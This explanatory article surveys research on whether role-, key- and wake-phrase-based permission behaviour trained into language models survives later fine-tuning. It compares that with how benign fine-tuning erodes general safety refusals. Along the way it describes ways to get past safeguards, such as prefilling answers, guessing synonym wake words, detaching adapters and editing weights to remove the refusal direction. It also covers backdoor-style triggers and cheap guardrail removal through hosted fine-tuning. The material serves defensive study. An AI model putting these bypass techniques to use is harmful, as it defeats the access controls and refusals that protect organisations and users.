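# Whether Trained Permission Behaviour Survives Later Fine-Tuning

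## What a trained permission is and what can change it after release

Permission behaviour is a language model's trained tendency to answer or refuse the same request depending on who is asking or what authority they show. The authority may be a job role written into the prompt or a key, which here means a secret string that unlocks restricted answers. The behaviour is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and people other than the original developer often do it.

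Suppose a supplier trains an assistant for use inside companies. Login software writes the user's role at the top of every prompt, and the assistant has learned to give salary records to human-resources staff and refuse everyone else. A customer then fine-tunes the assistant on a few thousand old support tickets about printer faults, forgotten passwords and late expense claims. No ticket mentions pay, and nobody at the customer wants to remove the salary rule. The tuned assistant handles tickets better, but the customer does not know whether it still refuses a warehouse clerk who asks what the finance director earns.

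### Permissions, general refusals and outside checks

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to decline certain requests from everybody, while a trained permission makes the refusal also depend on who is asking. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) represents an ordinary model as a probability distribution $P(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a request $x$, and a role-aware model as $P(y \mid x, r)$, where $r$ is the asker's role. Each role has an access set $\mathcal{A}(r)$ of requests it may make, and a senior role inherits the sets of the roles beneath it. The ideal model answers $x$ if it is in $\mathcal{A}(r)$ and otherwise refuses with probability 1.

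In the salary case $x$ stays fixed, word for word, while $r$ changes from human resources to warehouse, and the right output flips.

The usual argument for trained permissions is that refusing everyone fails legitimate users. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that won't discuss prescription drugs with the public and therefore won't discuss them with a licensed clinician either. The paper's model unlocks medical answers when the prompt contains a key of ten random tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

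The difference matters for interpreting the evidence, because most experiments on later fine-tuning measure general safety refusals. If a model loses its refusals after fine-tuning, there is some reason to worry about its permissions too, but one loss does not reliably imply the other. Both require the model to recognise a kind of request, but a permission also requires it to base its answer on a few words about the asker. Later training could damage either ability without damaging the other.

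Business software usually handles the salary question outside any model. Under role-based access control, administrators assign permissions to roles and roles to people. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) gives the example of a human-resources role that holds the permissions for personnel work. When the clerk's account queries the payroll table, the database checks the clerk's role against the access rule and always returns nothing. Training a model on support tickets cannot change that rule, because it is stored outside the model.

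A second language model can also do the checking. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a policy lets a user see the names of employees and departments but not their pay. When the user asked for average salaries, a single model with the policy in its prompt wrote the forbidden database query anyway. A separate verifier model compared the query with the policy and blocked it. The first model was following a prompt and had no permission training, so the case illustrates the kind of failure at issue but does not measure trained permissions.

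Outside controls cannot always replace a trained permission. Liu and colleagues considered using an outside module to pick acceptable replies from a general model, but objected that each draft reply may mix public and restricted material. A user without the key could then end up with no usable reply, even when public knowledge would answer the question. A database can withhold salaries that software fetches from a payroll table, but it cannot withhold salaries that training has put into the model's weights. In that case, the learned refusal is the main barrier keeping the clerk from seeing them.

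### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A training example is a pair: a prompt $x$ and the reply $y$ that the trainer wants. For the customer in the example, $x$ is a ticket and $y$ is what a good support agent wrote back. Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each token of the wanted reply, given the tokens before it.
2. The training program turns those probabilities into one number, the loss, which is high when the model found the wanted reply unlikely.
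3. It works out, for every trainable weight, which direction of change would lower the loss.
4. It moves each of those weights a little way in that direction and takes the next batch of examples.

The standard supervised loss over a dataset $D$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the reply and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. In its simplest form the update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the size of the step.

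A supplier can use the same loss to train a permission into a model. Klisura and colleagues did so with prompts that contained the user's role and permissions. The target reply was a database query in roughly half the examples and the phrase "Access Denied" in the rest. They computed the loss only on the reply, so the model used the role text as context but was not trained to predict it.

Now suppose $D$ contains only support tickets. The sum then has no term for the clerk's salary question, so it neither penalizes nor rewards making the refusal less likely. But the same weights serve both tasks, so training on the tickets may still disturb the permission, or may leave it alone. The formula alone cannot determine which will happen, so someone has to measure it.

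### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and merging

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, each customised version is then another set of 175 billion numbers to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the common cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. It freezes an original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, and learns a small addition to it:

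$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},$$

where the rank $r$ (a number now, no longer a role) is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The pair $B$ and $A$, over all the matrices treated this way, makes up the adapter.

A square matrix of GPT-3's internal width, 12,288, holds 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 weights. With $r = 4$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304, or about 0.065% as many. Hu and colleagues report a larger reduction for the whole model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes per customised version, because they gave adapters to only two kinds of matrix. Other users add adapters more widely. *BaLoRA* (2026), which builds on LoRA, describes the method as adding them to every linear layer. So a supplier who hears only that a customer "used LoRA" knows little about how much of the model the customer changed.

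Training an adapter can override the permission even when $W_0$ is frozen. For an input $h$, the layer's output is $W_0h + BAh$. $B$ begins at zero, so the model with a new adapter at first behaves exactly as shipped, but once training begins, the second term can cancel whatever the first contributed to a refusal. Freezing $W_0$ does make the change reversible, since subtracting $BA$ restores $W_0$ and the supplier's original behaviour. This reversibility is a weakness when the supplier ships the permission itself as a separate adapter, because anyone who holds the files can run the model without it.

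Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training. Hu and colleagues also use "merge" for adding a single adapter into its own base model. That is a different and much less disruptive operation, because it only stores the sum that the model was already computing.

### Who runs the training and who can check the result

The customer with the support tickets is doing benign fine-tuning, because the data are harmless and nobody means to weaken a safeguard. Somebody else might train the same assistant in order to get at the salaries. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for safeguards under modification, makes the same distinction between accidental and malicious tampering. Merging can be either, because a customer may combine two models just to get the skills of both.

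How much a model can be changed after release depends on who holds the weights. If the weights are open, anyone may download, run and change them. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights.

| Change | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | The customer uploads tickets; the provider trains and can screen both the data and the tuned model | The customer trains on its own machines; the supplier sees neither the data nor the result |
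| Deliberate removal | The attacker has to get training data past the provider's screening | The attacker can train on anything, edit weights directly or detach an adapter |
| Merging | The customer has no weights to merge, unless the service allows downloads | Anyone can combine the model with compatible ones |

Hosted fine-tuning is probably safer for general harms. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says that the customer uploads at least ten examples and OpenAI updates the weights. OpenAI then tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks deployment if too many replies fail in any one category. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the newest model on offer, describes screening before and after training for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Neither company describes a test that makes the same request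 under two different roles. OpenAI's categories include sensitive data, but OpenAI judges the replies against its own policy. A human-resources officer may be allowed to see a salary figure that other employees may not, and a general harm filter has no access to the employer's rule about who may see it. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, and they need these to check whether a permission still holds.

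Early screening also failed to stop deliberate removal of safety training. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that researchers broke the safety guardrails of OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo through the public fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. That result concerns general refusals on a model now several generations old, but it shows that keeping the weights private does not by itself protect the behaviour trained into them.

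A supplier may also have used the hosted service to install the permission. OpenAI accepts a previously fine-tuned model as the starting point for a new job, so the supplier can train the salary rule in one job and train on the support tickets in the next. But according to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI stopped taking new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026 and will end new jobs for the remaining active ones on January 6, 2027. After that, tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, but a customer who finds a broken permission won't be able to retrain the model there. Hosted tuning is still available elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a service in which the customer sets the adapter size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier on the learning rate, and receives an endpoint, an address to which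 it can send requests.

Some services fit partly in both columns. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* runs LoRA training on its own hardware, but the customer writes the training loop, chooses the loss, and can download the trained weights afterwards. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights of the company's model Inkling are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and that customers can also fine-tune it on Tinker. A supplier whose plans assume hosted fine-tuning needs to know whether customers can download the weights.

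Hossain and colleagues point out that when a model's weights are open, the developer cannot enforce a defence during or after someone else's fine-tuning. A customer who has downloaded the assistant can test it more thoroughly than any user of a hosted endpoint could, because the customer can inspect the weights. But nothing obliges the customer to test it, and the supplier, who knows the salary rule best and probably has the test questions, may never see the tuned model.

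### False permits and false denials

A permission can fail in two ways. A false permit is a restricted answer given to someone without permission, such as a clerk who asks for a salary. A false denial is a refusal given to someone with permission, such as a human-resources officer who asks for the same salary. The false permit rate is the share of requests from people without permission that the model answers, and the false denial rate is the share of requests from people with permission that it refuses. Almheiri and colleagues report these as false positive and false negative rates, while Klisura and colleagues call the false permit rate leakage. A reply that looks like a refusal can still be a false permit. Klisura and colleagues saw smaller models open with "Access Denied" and then write out all or part of the forbidden query.

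A model trained to follow permissions can wrongly grant and wrongly deny requests even before a customer fine-tunes it. When Almheiri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer or refuse based on role, it wrongly granted 25.8% of unauthorised requests and wrongly denied 19.5% of authorised ones on one of their two kinds of test data. Measuring the effect of later training therefore requires a comparison with the model as released.

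Suppose the supplier in the salary example writes 100 salary questions and asks the assistant each one twice, once as human resources and once as a warehouse clerk. The numbers are invented. As shipped, the assistant answers the clerk 4 times and refuses human resources 6 times. Two customers then fine-tune it on their own harmless support tickets. The first customer's tickets all end with the agent giving the user what they wanted. After tuning, that customer's model answers the clerk 35 times and still refuses human resources 6 times, so only false permits have risen. In the second customer's tickets, agents routinely say they can't discuss personal details in chat and refer people to a different office. That customer's model refuses human resources 40 times and still answers the clerk 4 times, so only false denials have risen.

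Overall accuracy falls from 95% to 79.5% for the first customer and to 78% for the second. These similar figures hide the difference between the first customer's data leak and the second's wrongly refused payroll office. The sum of the false permit and false denial rates measures how much the role still affects the answers. If a model ignores the role and answers a share $a$ of these questions whoever asks, its false permit rate is $a$ and its false denial rate is $1 - a$, so the sum is 1. The sum is 0.10 for the shipped assistant and 0.41 and 0.44 for the two tuned ones, so the role still affects their answers, though much less than before. A model that refused every salary question would score exactly 1, but a customer who tested it only from the clerk's account would find nothing wrong.

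## How permissions are trained into a model and what their authors tested

Researchers have trained permissions into language models using several kinds of credential, including a secret string, a job role, a login and a wake phrase. Some of these permissions took only a few hundred examples to train, and most work well immediately after training. Tests of the same models after further fine-tuning are much harder to find.

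### A secret key in the system prompt

SudoLM divides questions into public ones, which the model should answer for everyone, and privileged ones, which it should answer only when the prompt contains a secret key. Liu and colleagues made the key by drawing ten random numbers, each the index of a token in the model's vocabulary, and converting them to text. The result is gibberish that nobody would type by accident. The key goes in the system prompt, the instructions that software places before the user's message. When the researchers put it in the user's question instead, the fine-tuned model treated it as garbled foreign text and tried to decipher it.

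The training data are preference pairs, each with a prompt, a reply the model should favour and a reply it should avoid. For a privileged question, the two replies swap roles when the key appears.

| Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged question with the key | Detailed answer | Refusal |
| Privileged question without the key | Refusal | Detailed answer |
| Public question | Detailed answer | Refusal |

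SudoLM learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, a method that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this training. Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the system prompt with or without the key, $y_w$ the preferred reply and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{f_\theta(y_w\mid c,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid c,x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{f_\theta(y_l\mid c,x)}{f_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid c,x)}\right),$$

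where $f_\theta$ is the model in training, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two copies are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Take $\beta = 0.1$ for illustration. If training makes the preferred reply 22,000 times likelier than it was and the rejected reply 22,000 times less likely, the bracket comes to 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. Factors of that size are ordinary, because the probability of a whole reply is a product over many tokens.

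The equations Liu and colleagues published include one loss term for privileged questions with the key and one for public questions without it. Their description of the data also calls for refusals to privileged questions without the key, but neither term covers those pairs. Anyone rebuilding the method has to add them to the loss, because the model learns to refuse from them.

### What SudoLM's scores mean

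The researchers tested SudoLM on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. In the medical test, the privileged questions came from patients writing to an online doctor service, and GPT-4 wrote 1,000 public questions on other subjects. The other test used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors. Because the authors are fictional, the researchers first had to train the models on facts about them. They then made the 400 questions about 20 of the authors privileged and left the other 3,600 public.

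In these tests, precision is the share of detailed answers that went to someone entitled to one, and recall is the share of entitled requests that got a detailed answer. Llama 3 8B reached 99.67% precision and 100% recall on the medical questions, and 98.88% precision and 95.30% recall on TOFU.

The TOFU precision is less impressive than it looks because entitled requests outnumber the others ten to one, so a model that answered every request would still score 90.91%. The published figures imply that Llama 3 8B answered about 43 of the 400 privileged questions when the prompt had no key, a false permit rate of 11%. The same arithmetic gives 17% for Llama 2 7B and 1% for Llama 2 13B. On the medical questions, Llama 3's false permit rate comes to 0.5%.

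The medical boundary is probably easier to learn than TOFU's, because it separates medicine from everything else. In TOFU, the model must distinguish 20 authors from 180 others who are the subject of similar questions. A rule that hides salaries but allows other personnel questions looks more like TOFU. Recall pools key holders with people asking public questions, so a builder cannot tell from it how often the model refused somebody who had supplied the right key.

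Liu and colleagues tested robustness to wrong keys, using ten false keys at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 random tokens). They report that all three models refused every privileged question in both tests. This is surprising because two of the models answered 11% and 17% of privileged TOFU questions with no key. Perhaps random tokens in the system prompt make refusal more likely. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the test gives no information about fine-tuning. It also doesn't show what happens when a supplier replaces a leaked key, which requires training the model again because SudoLM's key is fixed at training time.

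### Role policies for database queries

Unlike a key, a role need not be secret. The model has to work out what the role allows, and Klisura and colleagues built a demanding test of this from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases with plain-language questions and matching queries. They gave each database four roles: one with access to everything, one with access to only some tables, one with access to all tables but only some columns, and one with access to very little. A rule-based program then marked each question as permitted if the tables and columns available to the role were enough to answer it. This produced about 19,600 labelled requests for Spider and 35,800 for BIRD. These roles are finer-grained than the permissions in PermLLM, which trains on data divided by broad domain, such as finance and health care.

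The researchers compared three designs: a single model with the policy in its prompt, the same setup plus a separate verifier (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments), and a model fine-tuned with LoRA. The LoRA training used only Spider, so results on BIRD show how well the learned behaviour transfers to unfamiliar databases and longer policies.

The table covers the two models tested with all three designs, with no worked examples in the prompts. Each false permit rate is 100% minus the published recall, which is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. "Correct queries" is the share of permitted queries that ran and returned the right result.

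| System | Spider: false permits | Spider: correct queries | BIRD: false permits | BIRD: correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 43.9% | 8.9% | 38.7% | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B, verifier | 15.8% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 9.9% |
| Mistral 7B, LoRA | 7.1% | 75.6% | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 42.3% | 25.2% | 17.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verifier | 12.4% | 33.3% | 7.3% | 15.5% |
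| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 7.8% | 68.6% | 24.6% | 25.5% |

LoRA training gave by far the most correct queries on Spider and also the most on BIRD. It let through the fewest forbidden queries on Spider, but the verifier let through fewer on BIRD. The trained Llama 3.1 let through more forbidden queries on BIRD than the untrained model did with the policy in its prompt. The trained models also refused too often on BIRD, where 44% of Mistral's refusals went to people who had permission. The comparison slightly favours the verifier design because its checker was a different and probably stronger model.

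For the LoRA-trained Mistral, Klisura and colleagues report false permit rates that rise with policy length, from 8% on policies averaging about 2,700 characters to 20% at about 8,000 and 40% at about 22,700. The recall printed beside the last figure implies 53%, so the exact rate for the longest policies is uncertain, but the rise is steep either way. These tests changed the database, the policy and the choice of verifier, but none included further training of the permission-trained model.

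Almheiri and colleagues used short role labels instead of full policies, and tested their models with different labels. The models rejected random or outside roles almost every time, but the instruction-tuned versions caught subtler mismatches only about 70% of the time. Malformed role text also caused problems. A customer could therefore weaken a permission just by changing how the login software writes the role, without any later fine-tuning.

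### Logins, wake phrases and scrambled outputs

In some designs the user never handles the credential that the model receives. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary login, which software checks outside the model. A small language model then rewords every question in a vocabulary that depends on the user's class. To build the two vocabularies, the researchers randomly split about 41,000 of the less common tokens into halves and strongly discouraged the small model from using the half assigned to the other class. The difference is slight, and the same science question may be worded with "essential" for one user and "necessary" for another. The main model learns to answer questions in one style and to refuse restricted topics in the other.

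Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way through OpenAI's service. It refused all the medical exam questions from the unauthorised user and answered 94.6% of those from the authorised one. On a set of legal tasks, it wrongly refused the authorised user about 15% of the time. To test robustness, the researchers pasted the opening words of a real answer into the conversation and asked the model to continue. This attack worked on GPT-4o at most 0.6% of the time, but on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini it worked 23% to 44% of the time, depending on the length of the opening. The attack changed only the prompt, not the weights, and the researchers did not test later training on text that had skipped the rewording step, such as a customer's support tickets.

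The credential in IdentityLock is a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" at the start of the prompt. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, designed it to protect a company if the access code for its hosted model leaked. They put the phrase before 90% of the training questions and kept the correct answers, then left it out of the other 10% and replaced those answers with "Sorry, I don't know." After training, six open-weight models answered nearly everything with the phrase and usually very little without it, though one still answered 14% of a Chinese exam set without it. GPT-4o mini, tuned through OpenAI's service, answered 1% of one set of exam questions and 19% of a set of medical conversations without the phrase.

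The robustness test, like SudoLM's, consisted of guesses, but its results were more informative. When the wake word was "Vivid", the synonyms "Bright", "Lively" and "Vibrant" each unlocked at least 99.8% of questions, and even "Spark", chosen at random, unlocked 33%. The invented wake word "SylphicMind" resisted guesses better, but "EtherealMind" still worked 99.8% of the time. The model had therefore learned to accept a range of words close to the wake word, whereas a password checker requires an exact match. Later training could widen or narrow that range, but Su and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

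*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines training with a run-time barrier. LoRA training teaches small models to respond to separate text keys for general, coding and mathematical requests. The serving software also scrambles the model's last internal state unless the right key is present. In Khan's tests, a key for the wrong role unlocked at most 10% of prompts. The design assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling step, but a customer running the weights on its own machines could. Khan did not train the locked models further.

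### A permission measured after later fine-tuning

*Backdoor4Good* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the support-ticket case. It treats a permission as a useful backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Password-locked models are similar in that they hide chosen abilities until the prompt contains a secret string.

Their access-control task uses a marker in the system prompt. With the marker, the model should announce that medical access is granted and then answer a patient's question. Without it, the model should give a disclaimer and refer the patient elsewhere. The researchers trained this behaviour with LoRA on 200 examples with the marker and 200 without. Before any further training, the marker unlocked medical answers every time on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, and 82% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. None of the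 four models showed the unlocked behaviour without it.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, either on Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers, or on programming data. Both datasets were benign, so the results are direct evidence of whether a trained permission survives benign fine-tuning. The triggered behaviours often survived training on Dolly. Programming data, which differed more from the original training, weakened some of them. The effect varied by model and task.

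The published measure of survival is the share of prompts with the marker that still produce the intended behaviour. When that share falls, false denials rise, because more clinicians who supply the right credential get the disclaimer. Li and colleagues write that the behaviours mainly faded and did not become erratic. That would be reassuring, but they give no rates after the update for prompts without the marker, so the number of false permits the later training caused is unknown. Even a low rate might mislead. The unlocked behaviour includes the announcement that access is granted, so a model that gave everyone medical answers without the announcement might not be counted as leaking.

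Li and colleagues also found that the behaviour lasted best when later training left the system prompt largely unchanged, and that it weakened when the new data contained strong or competing system instructions. Suppliers can act on this. In the salary example, tickets that carry the supplier's usual role line would be safer than tickets that open with the customer's own long instructions, though the supplier would need to measure the difference on the actual model.

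| Work | Credential | Robustness tests | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (SudoLM) | Ten random tokens in the system prompt | Wrong keys of three lengths | None |
| Klisura and colleagues | Role and policy in the prompt | Unfamiliar databases, longer policies, different verifiers | None |
| Saha and colleagues (sudoLLM) | Login, passed on through wording | New question sets, prompt attacks | None |
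| Su and colleagues (IdentityLock) | Wake phrase | Synonyms and random guesses | None |
| Khan (K-OTG) | Text key for each role | Keys for other roles | None |
| Li and colleagues (Backdoor4Good) | Marker in the system prompt | Several triggers in one model | General instructions or code; only the marker's success rate reported |

None of these six works reports both false permits and false denials after benign fine-tuning. There is some evidence for the other sense of "key", a set of weights that the owner withholds. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes AdaLoc, a system that kept accuracy too low for unauthorised users to use the model, even after it had adapted to new tasks. However, the models tested were image classifiers, which have no conversational permissions.

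### Why a near-perfect score does not carry over

A test of the released model records which reply won. It does not record by how much. For the clerk's salary question, let $m(\theta)$ be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of an answer that reveals the salary. If the model always gives the likelier of these two replies, it refuses whenever $m(\theta)$ is above zero. Later training moves the weights by some amount $\delta$, and for a small move

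$$m(\theta + \delta) \approx m(\theta) + \nabla m(\theta)\cdot\delta .$$

The released score shows only that $m(\theta)$ was positive on the test questions. It doesn't show the size of that margin or the value of the last term, which depends on the customer's data and training settings.

As an invented example, suppose two assistants each refuse the clerk on all 100 salary questions, the first with a margin of about 1 and the second with a margin of about 8. If fine-tuning on tickets lowers both margins by 3, the first starts revealing salaries while the second still refuses every time, even though their scores before the update were identical. Measuring the margin would help somewhat, but the same tickets may move two models by different amounts, so even a wide margin doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

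A model that refuses perfectly on one kind of question can fail on another, even when its weights do not change. For comparison with their rewording method, Saha and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning, with the user's identity stated in the prompt. The resulting models refused the unauthorised user on 100% of medical questions written by patients, the style used in training. On multiple-choice questions from medical exams, GPT-4o refused 1% and GPT-4.1-mini refused none. The models had apparently learned to refuse a particular style of medical question rather than the wider rule. A customer's update is a harder test because it changes the weights and often introduces new kinds of question.

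Backdoor4Good offers a more direct comparison. One of its other triggers is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, and at release it did so 100% of the time on all four models. Li and colleagues found that safety controls of this kind appeared more sensitive to later fine-tuning than the other behaviours in some of the models, although their scores at release did not show this.

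## How much safety training ordinary fine-tuning removes

Li and colleagues found a sign that safety controls fade sooner than other trained behaviours, but they tested only a small set of triggers on four models. There is far more evidence about general refusals. None of the safety experiments below involved a role or a key, so they apply to permissions only by analogy. They are still the best available guide to how far harmless data can unintentionally shift a model's behaviour.

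### The first reports

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless public datasets, including Dolly and Alpaca. Both models then answered more harmful requests. The same study's ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo used data that a provider can screen for, but a filter for harmful text would find nothing to flag in Alpaca.

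In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B chat model on different sets of 1,000 Dolly examples and measured the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The rate ranged from 0% to 45% depending on the set. For the newer Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 5% to 80%. The researchers had sorted the examples by predicted risk, so random samples would vary less. Even so, a supplier who knows that a customer "trained on Dolly" can't infer much about how often the model will comply with harmful requests.

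### Text models in 2026

The largest recent set of measurements comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They used LoRA to fine-tune each of eight open-weight chat models separately on five harmless datasets, with three random seeds per dataset and 1,600 examples per run. They then sent every model the same 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers.

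The table gives harmful compliance rates, averaged over the three runs and rounded.

| Model | As released | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 47% | 45% | 39% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 26% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Ministral 8B | 24% | 66% | 50% | 83% | 24% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1% | 23% | 38% | 9% | 28% | 0% |
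| Qwen3 14B | 1% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 17% | 19% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1% | 19% | 15% | 19% | 2% | 1% |

The choice of data matters most. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (programming requests) contain open-ended instructions with helpful replies, and they weakened refusals in every model. GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedQA (medical exam questions) each train one narrow task and mostly had no effect. Support tickets look more like the first group, which puts the salary assistant at greater risk. But it isn't safe to approve a customer's dataset based on its type, because GSM8K took OLMo 2 from 1% to 28%.

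Results also vary by chance. Qwen3 14B answered 10%, 13% or 36% of the harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca, in runs that differed only in their random seed. A customer who retrains on the same tickets with the same settings can therefore get a noticeably different model, and tests of the earlier model don't cover the new one.

Refusals begin to weaken early in fine-tuning. Among the runs that ended with clearly weaker refusals, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 percentage points after 200 examples, out of a final rise of 22.

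Other LoRA studies found much less damage, or none. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) picked the version of each tuned model that did best at its new task, as a real customer would, and asked it 1,840 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% after tuning on GSM8K, but fell to 3.6% when the model was tuned on a set of science questions instead. Qwen3 4B's share fell from 27% to 8.5% and 14.2% on the same two datasets. Safety usually dipped in the first two passes through the data and then recovered, and the researchers could not explain why. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3B Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after LoRA training on harmless data.

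In *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B complied with 34% to 39% of harmful requests after LoRA training on GSM8K and 33% to 38% after MedQA, depending on the test set. Cao and colleagues also used LoRA with the same model and datasets, but measured about 0% and 1% respectively. Asif and Amiri were proposing a defence and used plain LoRA as the baseline, so they had no particular reason to look for settings under which plain LoRA preserves refusals. That might explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it unless the settings matter enormously.

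Little of this research covers models that reason before they answer. Cao and colleagues tested one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Before fine-tuning, it complied with 44% of the harmful requests for which it completed its reasoning. After training on the instruction-style datasets, it almost stopped reasoning, so the researchers could not fairly compare its answers before and after and left it out of their main results.

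### Audio models

Models that take speech as input show the same weakness. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three of them on harmless spoken questions and answers, then played them harmful requests in a synthesised voice. The table shows harmful compliance after training on random samples from one dataset, the condition closest to an ordinary customer's fine-tuning.

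| Model | As released | 25% of the data | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 5.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |

Kimi-Audio's results are the worrying ones. A supplier who tested the model after fine-tuning it on half the data would have found it slightly safer than the released version, but the run on three quarters of the data gave unsafe responses at seven times the released model's rate. When Roh and colleagues picked harmless samples that they expected to be risky, the rate reached 87% in one Kimi-Audio run.

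They also trained two of the models on written transcripts of the same recordings. In one comparison, Audio Flamingo 3 rose to 20.2% after training on the audio but fell to 2.1% after training on the text, while Qwen2.5-Omni did worse with the text (16.4%) than with the audio (9.4%). So a permission test that uses typed questions may give the wrong result for a spoken assistant, and the direction of the error seems to depend on the model. This conclusion extrapolates from refusals, since nobody has run the experiment with roles.

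### When the trained behaviour is to stop refusing

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) studied a question closer to the supplier's in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They put a new behaviour into a model, fine-tuned the model on ordinary data, and measured how much of the behaviour remained. One of the two behaviours they tested was *not refusing*, so when the headline figures show that behaviour wearing off, the model is becoming safer.

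The researchers installed each behaviour by editing the weights directly, without training. They first recorded a model's internal state, a long list of numbers, on harmful and on harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $d$ that is tied to refusal. They then changed the matrices that write into that state:

$$W' = W - a\,(d\,d^{\top}W).$$

With $a = 1$, the matrix's output has no component along $d$, and the model largely stops refusing. A smaller $a$ shrinks that component without removing it. For the second behaviour, brevity, the researchers found a direction tied to short answers and changed the minus sign to a plus, which strengthens the component along that direction.

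They did this to five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then further trained all the weights in one of two ways. Supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. Reinforcement training ran for about 420 update steps, with the model writing answers to prompts and a second model scoring them. The table gives refusal rates on 100 harmful requests.

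| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised | Edit, then reinforcement | No edit, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
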